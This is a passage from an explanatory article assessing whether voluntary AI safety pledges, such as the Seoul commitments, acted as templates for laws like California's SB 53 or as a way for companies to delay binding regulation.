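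None of these cases had led to a ruling or a fine by early December.

### A template for laws or a way to delay them

Several supporters of the pledges told Transformer in 2024 that voluntary commitments were faster and more flexible than laws and let policymakers see prototypes of possible rules. Shannon Kellogg, an Amazon vice-president, said the White House commitments had "served as a foundation for a lot of the work here with policy makers".

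The resemblance between the Seoul commitments and SB 53 supports this view, since both have companies write and publish a framework. But MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* traces SB 53 to an earlier California bill, SB 1047, and to a policy report that stressed transparency. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, three months before the Seoul summit, and it already included written safety protocols. Anthropic and OpenAI had published their own protocols in 2023. The pledge and the law may both be based on what a few companies were already doing, in which case Seoul helped spread the idea but did not originate it.

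Critics think the pledges let companies look responsible while delaying real rules. A year after the first signing, Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy group, told Transformer that companies had assembled "the trappings" of responsible AI without much follow-through. The United States still had no binding rules then to make companies keep their promises.

The best evidence for this view is a letter that OpenAI (2025) sent to California while lawmakers were considering SB 53. The company asked the state to treat developers as compliant if they signed a parallel framework, such as the EU code, or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. A voluntary agreement would then have replaced a state duty. A California Assembly analysis also lists the Chamber of Progress as an opponent of the bill, and TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association as opposed unless it was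 amended.

But the signatories' behavior varied. Anthropic supported SB 53. OpenAI later backed four California bills, including one on independent safety assessments, and urged Congress to pass mandatory national rules, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*.

To show that the pledges delayed legislation, critics would also need to identify a law that would otherwise have passed sooner. The obvious candidate is California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, but his stated objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, not that voluntary commitments had made it unnecessary.

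It is easier to support the claim that companies got credit for little than that they used the pledges to delay regulation. Governments announced the pledges as achievements on the day of signing, before anyone could know whether companies would keep them. It is also plausible that the pledges served as a template, but mainly for publishing a safety framework and much less for the promise to stop developing or deploying a model if its risks could not be kept within limits.

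Governments are still collecting pledges. On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call, which includes a promise to share alerts about serious incidents and a hedged provision for outside testing. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. The Call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The fixed date in the Seoul commitments was the only feature that visibly got companies to act, so there is little reason to expect much from a pledge without a deadline.
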